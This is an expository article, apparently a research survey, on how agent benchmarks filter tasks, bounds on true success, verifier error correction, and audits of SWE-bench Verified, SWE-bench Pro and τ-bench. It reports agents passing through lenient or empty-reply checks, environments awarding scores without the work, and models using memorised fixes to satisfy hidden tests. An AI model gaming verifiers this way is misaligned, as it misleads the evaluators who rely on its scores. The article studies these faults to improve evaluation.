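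SessionFarmer also relies heavily on repair. Its automatic checks rejected 22 attempts to build an environment, but it lost only one episode at that stage. Lu and colleagues also looked at 30 tasks whose tests had changed in later revisions. Only 10 of these had started with tests that rejected every faulty variant, so discarding tasks instead of repairing their tests would have removed the other 20. The 30 tasks are not typical, because the researchers chose them for having been revised.

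A repair that made the tests too lenient could count as a success in FACET, because its stated conditions, unlike TerminalWorld's partial trials, don't require the verifier to reject half-finished work. The rise from 38% to 82% shows that most failed drafts could be made to run and pass the checks, but not that their verifiers became accurate.

### Tasks and runs left out of the results

Filtering can continue after a benchmark is built, when researchers decide which results to count. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) tests agents that write their own software tools and reuse them in later tasks. Its benchmark has 99 tasks in nine sessions, but it scores only tasks with deterministic verifiers, which always give the same verdict on the same output.

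Kaliyev and Maryanskyy left out one session of 11 tasks, in which agents work with a simulated online service, because they hadn't finished its verifiers. Another 24 tasks are warm-ups that they never intended to grade. Of the remaining 64, they could score 51.

Verifiers covered 38 of the 40 tasks about creating a tool, reusing it, or checking that it still worked later. They covered only 4 of the 8 tasks that require combining tools, and 9 of the 16 with unusual or faulty inputs. The overall score therefore gives these last two kinds of task less weight than the benchmark's design does. The researchers could still correct this by finishing the missing verifiers.

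Technical problems can remove more tasks than missing verifiers do. To test a method for grading an agent's work stage by stage, *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew 100 tasks from the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial code changes across 11 projects. Each task needs a container image, a packaged copy of its software environment. Images for 61 tasks would not load, so the study used the remaining 39.

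The researchers treated these as infrastructure failures and removed the affected tasks from both grading methods, so both were still compared on the same tasks. They had balanced the original sample across projects, but the removals may have made it uneven. In a second benchmark, ToolSandbox, they used only the 509 scenarios that run entirely on local software. Live services can go down, change their data formats or limit how often an agent calls them.

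Even when the task loads, the agent may fail to start. Chu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in several agent programs, which let a model issue commands. About 10% of TerminalWorld's tasks use old operating systems whose software repositories have shut down, and most of the agent programs couldn't be installed on them. With OpenHands, 43 of 200 attempts ended before the agent could begin. OpenHands solved 45.0% of all the tasks, or 57.3% of those it could start. Terminus-2, which needs no such installation, solved 62.5% of all the tasks, or 64.8% of those it could start. Leaving out the failed starts shrinks the gap between the two programs from 17.5 percentage points to 7.5.

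Both calculations are useful. A failure to install matters to someone choosing a program for old machines, but not to someone comparing how well the programs work once running. Chu and colleagues report both figures, so readers can see how much the choice of calculation changes the result.

### Counting failed runs as zero

Another approach is to filter tasks before testing any agents and then keep the list fixed. *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) does this with LEGO-REPO, a benchmark in which agents rebuild Python software packages from a description of their public functions and each project's own tests check the result.

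The researchers began with 1,309 software projects. Screening for suitable subjects, working packages and runnable tests left 573. Eight of these failed during setup, and 43 more had no stable standard for scoring, which left 522. The score for each task is

s = (g − f) / (c − f),

limited to values between 0 and 1. Here g is the number of tests that the agent's package passes, c the number that the original passes, and f the number that an empty package passes. Jin and colleagues require c − f to be at least 5, because a smaller difference would leave too little room to distinguish good work from none.

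Once Jin and colleagues had chosen the 522 tasks, they counted every failed run as zero. A baseline agent, which revises its code in response to test results, scored zero on 214 tasks. They attribute 35 of these zeros to problems with the environment or required software, but keep them in the average. Leaving them out would raise the baseline's average from 0.318 to about 0.341.

This rule is somewhat unfair to the agent, but it keeps the same tasks in every average. It also means no one has to decide which failures are the agent's fault, which can be difficult. On the same 522 tasks, the researchers' own system had 18 zeros in the environment category and the baseline had 35. Failures that look like environment faults may therefore depend partly on which system is running.

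### The missing scores of dropped tasks

Construction records show how many episodes builders dropped at each stage. Many of those episodes never got a working environment or usable tests, so there is no way to tell from the records how agents would have done on them. At best, builders can compare other features of the set before and after filtering.

Lu and colleagues report counts by programming language. From the 356 reconstructed episodes to the 242 finished tasks, the count fell from 84 to 64 in Go (76% retained), from 20 to 11 in Rust (55%), and from 43 to 20 in a group of less common languages (47%). They caution against reading these figures as acceptance rates for each language. The numbers are small, and a few projects supply many of the episodes. Still, less common languages make up a smaller share of the finished benchmark than of the reconstructed episodes.

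Chu and colleagues sort TerminalWorld's 1,530 finished tasks by purpose. Only 5 involve processing audio, video or images, while 350 involve scripts and automation. Without the same breakdown for the original recordings, it is unclear whether people seldom record media work or the filter removes it.

An experiment with FACET gives limited evidence about difficulty. Its developers ran three task-building procedures on the same 500 pairs of skills, then had one agent attempt every task that was kept.

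| Procedure | Valid tasks from 500 inputs | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified version of FACET | 78 (15.6%) | 80.8% |
| Procedure modelled on TerminalWorld | 139 (27.8%) | 58.8% |
| FACET | 350 (70.0%) | 25.1% |

The procedures that kept fewer tasks ended up with easier ones, as one would expect if strict filtering removes hard tasks. A complicated task has more files, requirements and tests that must agree with each other, so its first draft is more likely to contain an error. If builders discard such drafts, the benchmark becomes easier even though nobody intended it.

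But the three procedures also wrote different tasks from the same inputs. FACET adds detail to each scenario, and its tasks have about 23 tests on average, all of which an agent must pass. The low success rate on its tasks may also be partly due to faulty tests that rejected correct work. A better comparison would test the same agent on tasks from a single procedure, some that passed validation at the first attempt and some that passed only after repair. FACET's 350 tasks in this experiment include 182 of the first kind and 168 of the second, which is enough to compare them.

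## What a score on checkable tasks can imply about all tasks

A benchmark score can differ from an agent's success rate on all the tasks of interest because the benchmark drops some tasks and because the verifier can misgrade the tasks that remain. Simple algebra shows how large a difference each cause can make.

### Tasks without a score

Suppose a program can check a share p of a shop's customer-service tasks. An agent succeeds at a share a of these and at a share b of the rest. Its overall success is

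S = pa + (1 − p)b.

A benchmark of checkable tasks estimates a. If the verifier makes no mistakes, the benchmark overstates overall success by

a − S = (1 − p)(a − b).

This selection gap grows with the share of work that the benchmark leaves out and with the difference between a and b. If the agent does better on the tasks that no program can check, the gap is negative and the benchmark understates the agent's overall success.

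Let p = 0.3 and a = 0.8. Out of 100 tasks, 30 are checkable and the agent completes 24 of them. If it also completed half of the other 70, its total would be 59, and the benchmark would be 21 percentage points too high. But the shop doesn't know b. The agent might complete none of the 70 or all of them, so the shop can conclude only that

pa ≤ S ≤ pa + (1 − p),

which is a range from 0.24 to 0.94.

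The width of the range is 1 − p, the share of tasks without a score. Testing the agent on 1,000 cancellations instead of 30 would estimate a more precisely but give no information about b. Manski (2026) separates these two kinds of uncertainty in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, while an identification problem, such as outcomes that nobody observed, remains.

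Econometricians call a quantity partially identified when data and assumptions confine it to a range instead of a single value. The bounds above follow Manski's 1989 analysis of missing outcomes. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) illustrates that analysis with the probability that a homeless person has a home six months later. If researchers can't find some of the people again, the worst case is that none of the missing people has a home, and the best case is that all of them do.

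A related literature studies selective labels, which are outcomes that can be observed only after a particular earlier decision. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant fails to return only if a judge released that defendant. Judges don't release defendants at random, just as benchmark builders don't keep tasks at random.

The same formula works for any filter if p is the share of work the filter keeps. TerminalWorld kept 1.9% of its recordings. If an agent solved 60% of the kept tasks, its success rate on the original pool could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. That pool includes aimless typing that few people would want an agent to reproduce, so a narrower definition of the work of interest would raise p, but someone has to choose that definition before the calculation is meaningful.

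Ranges this wide have long put researchers off. Manski recounts that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similar worst-case treatment of unanswered surveys in 1954, and that Cochran later judged the results too wide to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range shows how little the data can establish without further assumptions. Anyone who wants a narrower range should state the assumptions that produce it.

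### Assumptions that narrow the range

The table shows what some simple assumptions would do for the shop.

| Assumption about b | Range for overall success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 to 0.94 |
| b is no higher than a | 0.24 to 0.80 |
| b is within 0.1 of a | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| b equals a | 0.80 |

Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility": the more a researcher assumes, the less believable the conclusion becomes.

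Reading a benchmark score as the agent's success at all work relies on the last assumption in the table, that whether an outcome is missing has nothing to do with what it would have been. Statisticians call such outcomes missing at random. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. It seems especially doubtful for a filter that selects tasks by the kind of work they involve, keeping cancellations and dropping apologies.

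The assumption that b is no higher than a may look safer, and a theoretical argument in Majumdar's *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) could support it. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as the fraction of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. The ceiling is 1 for a formal proof, because the problem statement determines what counts as correct, and lower for creative writing, because the right output also depends on tastes that the prompt doesn't contain.

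But a ceiling limits only the best possible performance, and an agent can be far below it on a hard proof yet write a good letter. Filters also remove many unambiguous tasks. The recordings that TerminalWorld dropped for being too short include some that would be very easy for an agent, so b could be higher than a.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) takes a more flexible approach. It limits how much the observed and unobserved cases may differ, then varies the limit to find where a conclusion fails. Suppose the shop wants to claim that its agent succeeds at more than half of all tasks. The claim is true if b is above 0.37, so it fails only if the agent does at least 43 percentage points worse on the unscored work. The shop can then discuss whether so large a drop is plausible, which is easier than guessing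 b.

Rambachan and colleagues used this method on loan applications to an Australian bank, which could observe defaults only among people who had received a loan. When they analyzed only those people, a credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how different the applicants without loans would have to be for this disparity to disappear, and called the result a breakdown level.

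Information about the dropped tasks can also narrow the range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single value instead of a range by assuming that outcomes are missing at random among cases with the same recorded features, and that the outcome has some chance of being observed for every combination of features. Suppose the shop's 30 checkable tasks are 20 cancellations, of which the agent completes 18, and 10 refunds, of which it completes 6. The other 70 are 20 cancellations and 30 refunds that go through a partner's live system, plus 20 apologies. If the agent's success rate on each kind of task is the same in the live system, it will complete 18 more cancellations and 18 more refunds. That brings the total to 60 completed tasks before counting the apologies, which narrows the range to 0.60 to 0.80.

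The remaining uncertainty is all about apologies. Reweighting cancellations and refunds cannot remove it, because the benchmark contains no apologies. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the same objection to reweighting in general. When people always decide a certain kind of case the same way, outcomes for that kind may never be observed, and a model can only extrapolate to it.

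Two benchmarks drawn from the same pool of work may together give a narrower range than either does alone. Suppose a second team takes a random sample of the shop's tasks, builds different verifiers, and can check 40% of the sample. The same agent succeeds at 30% of the checkable tasks. The second team's range is 0.12 to 0.72, and the first team's is 0.24 to 0.94. Overall success must lie in both ranges, so it is between 0.24 and 0.72. Manski describes such intersections for patients treated by different doctors. The method requires both ranges to bound the same quantity. The three task-building procedures in the FACET experiment don't meet this condition because they produced different tasks, which have no common success rate to bound.

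### When the verifier gives wrong verdicts

So far the verifier has made no mistakes. Now let s be the agent's true success rate on the checkable tasks, the quantity called a above. The verifier accepts a share t of correct work and a share f of incorrect work. The pass rate that the benchmark reports is

q = st + (1 − s)f.

The first term is correct work that the verifier accepts, and the second is false acceptances. Solving for s gives

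s = (q − f) / (t − f).

Suppose the agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts (t = 0.9) and 20% of incorrect ones (f = 0.2), the agent's true success rate is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, so the reported 60% is slightly too high. The 60 passes are then about 51 of the 57 correct attempts and 9 of the 43 incorrect ones. If t = 0.7 and f = 0.1, the true rate is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, so the reported 60% is much too low.

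This correction comes from medicine, where it is used to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In medical terms, t is the test's sensitivity and 1 − f is its specificity. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. With a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, the corrected figure is 2.4%. Few participants had HIV, so even a small rate of false positives could account for over half of the positive results.

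Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same formula for judge models and work out when the reported score is too high. In the notation used here, it overstates success if s is below

f / (f + 1 − t)

and understates it if s is above. For a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.67. An agent that truly succeeds 30% of the time would score 41%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score 83%. An imperfect verifier therefore tends to flatter weak agents and penalise strong ones.

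The correction fails if t equals f, because the verifier then accepts correct and incorrect work equally often and its verdicts carry no information. If t is only slightly larger than f, dividing by the small difference magnifies any error in the estimates. Edwards and colleagues also point out that some pass rates are impossible. A verifier that accepts 20% of incorrect work can't produce a pass rate of 15%, so a result like that means the assumed f is wrong or the sample is too small.

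This check rules out very little. A pass rate of 0.6 could come from a true success rate of 0, if the verifier accepts 60% of incorrect work, or of 1, if it rejects 40% of correct work. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a judge model that looked for defects in the work of commercial agents and found only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true share might be around 50%. If it reports none, its result puts no limit on the true share without independent human data.

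### How two agents can change places

Errors in a score matter less if they affect all agents equally. If t and f are the same for agents X and Y, then

q_X − q_Y = (t − f)(s_X − s_Y).

As long as t is larger than f, the better agent still scores higher, apart from chance variation. But its lead shrinks. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a true lead of 10 points would appear as 7.

But the rates may differ between agents. An agent that often finds unusual solutions will be wrongly failed more often by tests written for the usual one. Another may often produce work that is almost right, which lenient tests accept. The table combines such a difference with the selection gap, again assuming that 30% of tasks are checkable.

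| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reported pass rate on checkable tasks | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Share of correct work accepted (t) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Share of incorrect work accepted (f) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| True success on checkable tasks | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Success on all other tasks | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Overall success | 0.67 | 0.52 |

X leads on the benchmark. Once the shop corrects for verifier errors, Y leads by 20 points. But X is better across all the shop's work, because it does much better on the tasks the benchmark leaves out. If the shop fixed its verifier but ignored the missing tasks, it would have better evidence than before, but it would switch to Y from X, which had been the right choice only by luck.

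Even with a perfect verifier, a lead on checkable tasks seldom guarantees an overall lead. Suppose a fraction p of all tasks is checkable, and agent X leads agent Y by d on those tasks, with scores running from 0 to 1. Y could lead by as much as 1 on the rest, so X is certain to lead overall only if pd > 1 − p. If p is 0.8, X needs a lead of more than 25 percentage points on the checkable tasks, and if p is 0.5 or less, no lead is large enough.

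*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an actual case in which grading errors reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam with an answer key, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judge models put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (t − f of 0.09 and 0.18) than for Qwen (0.38 and 0.53). Applying one shared correction to both models put Gemma even further behind, by 33.0 and 21.8 points.

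These were judge models, and a program may treat different agents more evenly. But rankings based on software tests also change when the tests do. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified and regraded the work of the top 30 agents. The leader dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and fell to fifth place, while the runner-up dropped from 77.4% to 65.4% and moved into first. Some agents had evidently gained more than others from gaps in the original tests. *UTBoost* (2025) had earlier added tests to the same benchmark, which changed 11 of 45 rankings.

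Neither result proves that the new order is correct, since stricter tests may reject more correct work. Many of the agents were also nearly tied already. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds too little evidence to separate neighbouring entries at the top of this leaderboard, so small changes in rank may mean little.

### Tasks kept because an agent solved them

Some benchmark builders keep a task only if an agent has solved it. This filter is attractive because a success is good evidence that the task works, though a failure is harder to interpret.

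*SearchArt* (2026) describes a Huawei Cloud system that writes search questions, mainly for training agents. A baseline model first tries to answer each question several times without searching, and the system removes the questions the model gets right or gives them lower priority. The same model then tries the rest with search tools. If it never succeeds, the question may be too hard for it, or may be ambiguous, lack evidence or have a wrong reference answer. A stronger agent then attempts the difficult questions, and the system discards any that the agent never answers correctly. The developers say they can't reliably establish that these questions have an answer or that the evidence supports it.

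Discarding these tasks is sensible for training data, where a wrong answer does harm and new questions are easy to produce. In a benchmark, the same rule removes the hardest valid tasks along with the broken ones. Suppose a builder has 100 candidate tasks and gives the filtering agent four attempts at each.

| Kind of task | Candidates | Chance of success per attempt | Expected to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
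| Valid, moderately hard | 60 | 0.5 | 56 |
| Valid, very hard | 30 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Broken | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The chance that a task survives is 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the agent's chance of success per attempt. The filter removes all 10 broken tasks and about 28 valid ones, nearly all of them very hard. The filtering agent would succeed 35% of the time on the full set of valid tasks and about 46% of the time on the tasks that remain, or 51% if the builder counted the four filtering attempts as its score.

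The filter also disadvantages agents whose strengths differ from the filtering agent's. An agent that solves 30% of the moderately hard tasks and 60% of the very hard ones succeeds at 40% of all the valid tasks, which makes it better than the filtering agent. On the tasks that the filter keeps, it scores about 33% and appears much worse. SearchArt's opening step would have the opposite effect in a benchmark, because removing whatever the baseline model can answer lowers that model's score by design.

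Running a reference solution largely avoids this problem because it can show that a task is solvable even if no agent can solve it. The oracle agent that Ma and colleagues used is a compromise, since it knows the expected result but can still fail at a hard task.

Studies of benchmarks can also select tasks by success. When Yu and colleagues extended their work to SWE-bench Pro, they drew their 150 tasks only from those that at least one agent on the leaderboard had passed. This makes sense for a study of false acceptances, which can occur only when an attempt passes. But the results can't show how good the tests are for tasks that every agent failed.

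### Where the missing numbers can come from

The formulas can't supply the values of b, t and f. To estimate t and f, somebody has to grade a sample of attempts independently of the verifier, including some that it rejected. In the example with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, reviewers who reread only the 60 accepted attempts would find about 9 of them wrong, or 14%. This differs from f, the share of incorrect attempts that the verifier accepts, and the reviewers still wouldn't know how many of the 40 rejected attempts were correct.

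A scorer's measured error rate also depends on which attempts are sampled. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) audited an automatic scorer that flagged unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. In a sample weighted towards difficult responses, 68% of its flags were right, compared with 87% in a balanced sample. A hard sample is good for finding faults, but its error rates may not apply to ordinary attempts.

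Reviewers may need to grade many examples. Lee and colleagues calculate that for a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 and a reported score of 30%, it takes about 200 graded examples to narrow the 95% confidence interval for true success to less than 10 points, even with unlimited test tasks. Comparing agents takes more, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. With 48 graded responses for each of two prompts, Crayton estimated the corrected difference between the prompts at 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

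To estimate b, somebody has to let agents attempt the dropped tasks and then judge the results, as some benchmarks that keep uncheckable work do. Even a small random sample would narrow the range considerably. If the shop's reviewers graded a random sample of 50 of the agent's attempts at unscored tasks and found 30 successful, the estimate of b would be 0.6, give or take 0.14. Overall success would then be about 0.66, with a range of roughly 0.56 to 0.76 instead of 0.24 to 0.94. This assumes that the reviewers judge correctly and that the agent can attempt the tasks at all. If builders dropped an episode because they couldn't rebuild its environment, the agent can't attempt it, and its contribution to b stays unknown.

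## Audits of tasks that passed the filter

Several groups have audited finished benchmarks for faults in the tasks that passed the filter. They have mostly checked whether the verifier grades those tasks correctly. SWE-bench Verified has had the closest scrutiny, even though software developers had already screened all its tasks.

### How OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI found that some SWE-bench tasks were nearly impossible for reasons that had little to do with programming ability. In one, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, asked why a function ignored an option named "copy". The library's programmers decided to retire the option, and their test requires the code to display a warning in the exact words they chose in a discussion that agents aren't shown.

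OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company screened SWE-bench for tasks with vague descriptions or tests that would reject valid solutions. A group of 93 developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, and three of them separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on both points. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave a 2 or 3 on either point or reported another major problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. It kept 500 of the remaining 540 or so. These included as many as possible of the tasks that would take a person over an hour, and OpenAI chose the rest at random.

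GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on the new selection. Agents' scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks at every level, so an easier mix of tasks does not fully explain the increase.

Neither rating covered tests that accept wrong work. A developer who thought a test was too easy to satisfy could say so only in a field for other problems. The review therefore protected less well against such tests than against those that reject correct work.

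### The 138 tasks that o3 often failed

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI ran o3, one of its reasoning models, 64 times on the benchmark and picked out the 138 tasks that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

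The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests were too strict and required details of the human's code that a correct solution didn't need. In 26, the tests were too broad and checked for features missing from the description. The other 7 had various faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI reviewed. OpenAI chose them because a model often failed them, and tasks with unfair tests are more likely to end up in such a group. The engineers did not review the other 362. If they judged correctly, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed. If all the unreviewed tasks were flawed too, the share would be 88.8%. For tests that are too strict, the true figure is probably close to the minimum, because o3 regularly passed the unreviewed tasks. Those passes don't rule out tests that are too lenient.

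OpenAI's engineers counted tasks, so a task that o3 failed a few times counts the same as one it failed in all 64 runs. Their result therefore doesn't measure how many of o3's failures came from bad tests, although *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarises it that way.

Still, 82 flawed tasks matter a great deal when scores are high. If no agent could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the 80.9% that models had already reached.

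One of OpenAI's examples of an over-strict test concerns pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code. A user complained that it ignored type hints, which are notes that specify, for example, that a value should be text. The human programmer's fix included a new function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name even though the complaint doesn't mention it. If an agent gives its function another name, or solves the problem without one, the import fails and the test file stops before checking any diagrams.

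The example of an over-broad test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for values of x that satisfy

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p),

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user pointed out that the function misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. With n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17, for instance, both 0⁵ and 289 leave a remainder of 0, because 289 is 17 × 17. An agent that reads this complaint will add the missing case. But the human programmer had dealt with three complaints in one change, which also extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The tests cover all three, while the task description contains only the one about zero. OpenAI found that models often made the fix they were asked for and then failed the tests for the other two.

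Mismatches like this also occur outside the tasks that o3 failed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an audit by Wang, Xu and He, who found that the issue and the code change did not match in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified, or about 68 tasks. OpenAI's engineers found over-broad tests in 26 of the 138 tasks they reviewed. The two groups may have defined the fault differently, but some of the gap between 68 and 26 probably comes from tasks that models can pass.

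### Solutions that models have seen before

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of these tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 and correctly predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

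SWE-bench takes its issues and fixes from public projects, so a model's training data may include them, a problem researchers call contamination. A memorised solution is especially useful when a test is unfair because it requires a function name or extra feature that the task doesn't reveal. An agent that hasn't memorised the solution can fix the problem properly and still fail such a test. Two models that program equally well can then get different scores because only one has memorised the solution.

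To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, while a judge model rated how much they revealed. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the description and the fix when given only a task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change and the comment above it word for word. GPT-5.2-Chat produced the exact fix for another task from a fragment of the complaint. OpenAI reports that every model it tested could reproduce such details for some tasks, but it gives only examples, not a count.

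*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports that, for each model it studied, over 65% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks showed evidence of leakage, and for over 18% the model could recall specific parts of the fix or the tests. The larger figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which it may sometimes be able to guess from the issue description. *Cross-Context Verification* cites earlier work in which models gave the right file path up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% for code from elsewhere. The 18% is therefore better evidence of memorised answers, though a model that can recall a fix when questioned may not have relied on it while solving the task.

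OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screens several SWE-bench benchmarks for tasks its model seems to have memorised and leaves them out of its headline scores. This is a further filter, and if developers exclude different tasks, their scores are no longer on the same benchmark.

### SWE-bench Pro and a withdrawn recommendation

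SWE-bench Pro was meant to be harder and more realistic. Its 731 public tasks span four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Leading models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI decided to audit this benchmark as well.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a broader search than the first audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one, investigating agents ran the tests, read the surrounding code and looked into common failures, and a researcher made the final judgment. In the other, five engineers assessed each task, forming their own view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before looking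 at the automated analysis.

| Step | Tasks | Share of the 731 |
|---|---|---|
| The automated filter flagged the task | 286 | 39.1% |
| The agents and a researcher judged it broken | 200 | 27.4% |
| The engineers judged it broken | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, a figure between those of the two reviews. Unlike the earlier 59.4%, this is a share of the whole public benchmark. But neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate excludes any faults the filter missed.

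Some of the broken tasks had over-strict tests or left out requirements that the tests enforced. Others had misleading instructions, or tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The two reviews differed most over weak tests, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

OpenAI traces many of these faults to the source material. The programmers who wrote the tests wanted to check one particular change, and had no reason to allow for other ways of making it. They had often worked out the details in long discussions that were not included in the task description. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates OpenAI's post to July 8, 2026. In the post, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation of SWE-bench Pro it had made less than five months earlier, and hoped that experienced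 developers would write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

### A checklist for ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to examine verifiers other than programming tests. They drew on earlier reports of faults, advice on software testing and their own experience of building benchmarks. They also studied 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that have won academic awards. The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and how openly the builders report weaknesses. A benchmark gets one point for each item it satisfies.

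Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten of these benchmarks. They found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in the reporting of all ten. They then tested how much some of the faults could change a score. The table gives several results, including one from CVE-Bench, an additional benchmark that they helped to repair.

| Benchmark | Work | Fault | Effect in percentage points |
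|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline part | Customer service | Doing nothing counts as success on requests the agent should refuse | Up to 38 too high |
| KernelBench | Programs for graphics processors | Test inputs vary in value but never in shape or memory layout | About 31 too high |
| WebArena | Using websites | Loose text matching and an unreliable judge model | 1.4 to 5.2 too high |
| CVE-Bench | Attacks on vulnerable web applications | A logged command counts as an attack even if it never ran | 32.5 too high |
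| OSWorld, browser part | Using a desktop computer | Websites changed after the builders wrote the checks | 28 too low |

Zhu and colleagues also found that some environments can award the score without the work being done.

The τ-bench result involves requests that the rules forbid, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. A good agent looks up the ticket, explains the rule and leaves the database alone. The verifier checks only that the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns an empty reply also passes. Such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a conference talk about the checklist, Zhu compares the do-nothing agent's 38% with 35% for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model.

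An agent could gain at most 38 points without earning them. An agent that refuses these requests for the right reasons deserves its points, so a real agent's score is usually overstated by less. The KernelBench figure, by contrast, comes from Zhu and colleagues' re-examination of programs that an AI system had actually written.

A null run would have revealed the fault in τ-bench. But under TerminalWorld's rule that every null run must fail, τ-bench's builders would have had to drop all 19 of these airline tasks. The benchmark would have been more accurate but covered less of the job, since refusing improper requests is an important part of customer service. The builders could instead have required the agent to explain its refusal to the customer, but then they would have needed a way to check the explanation.

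Zhu and colleagues found a second fault in CVE-Bench after noticing that agents succeeded suspiciously often at one kind of attack. The target server was easier to reach than the builders had intended, and fixing this lowered agents' success rates by 10%.

The error in OSWorld instead lowered the agent's score. The benchmark's browser part has 46 tasks, and 13 of them no longer worked because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. Those 13 are 28% of the browser tasks, so the reported loss of 28 points implies that the agent would otherwise have passed all of them.

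### Wrong answers in the airline tasks

The checklist does not replace examining each task. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks for the correctness of its expected answers because its builders said they had checked them by hand. Later reviewers found that many of those answers were wrong. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard page from Princeton University's HAL, keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks.

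In some of the other 24 tasks, the expected answer contains the wrong passenger details or a value of the wrong type. In others, it breaks the airline's rules, for instance by cancelling a flight that the policy forbids cancelling. The verifier then passes an agent that ignores the policy and fails one that follows it. Other tasks are ambiguous, or impossible because their dates have passed.

The cleaned set should be more accurate task by task, but it's smaller. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the margin of error for a single run is about 11 percentage points over 50 tasks and about 15 over 26. The Princeton group removed the faulty tasks instead of correcting them, so if those tasks involve more complicated rules than the rest, the cleaned set covers less of the difficult work.

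SWE-bench Verified shows the same limit of the checklist. Zhu and colleagues accepted its tasks as solvable because each came with a real programmer's fix. In a later audit, OpenAI found 82 tasks that were extremely difficult or impossible to solve from the description alone.

### Runs that a benchmark scored as failures

Auditors can also check how individual attempts were scored. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, to see whether the agents had really failed. The agents operated websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing.

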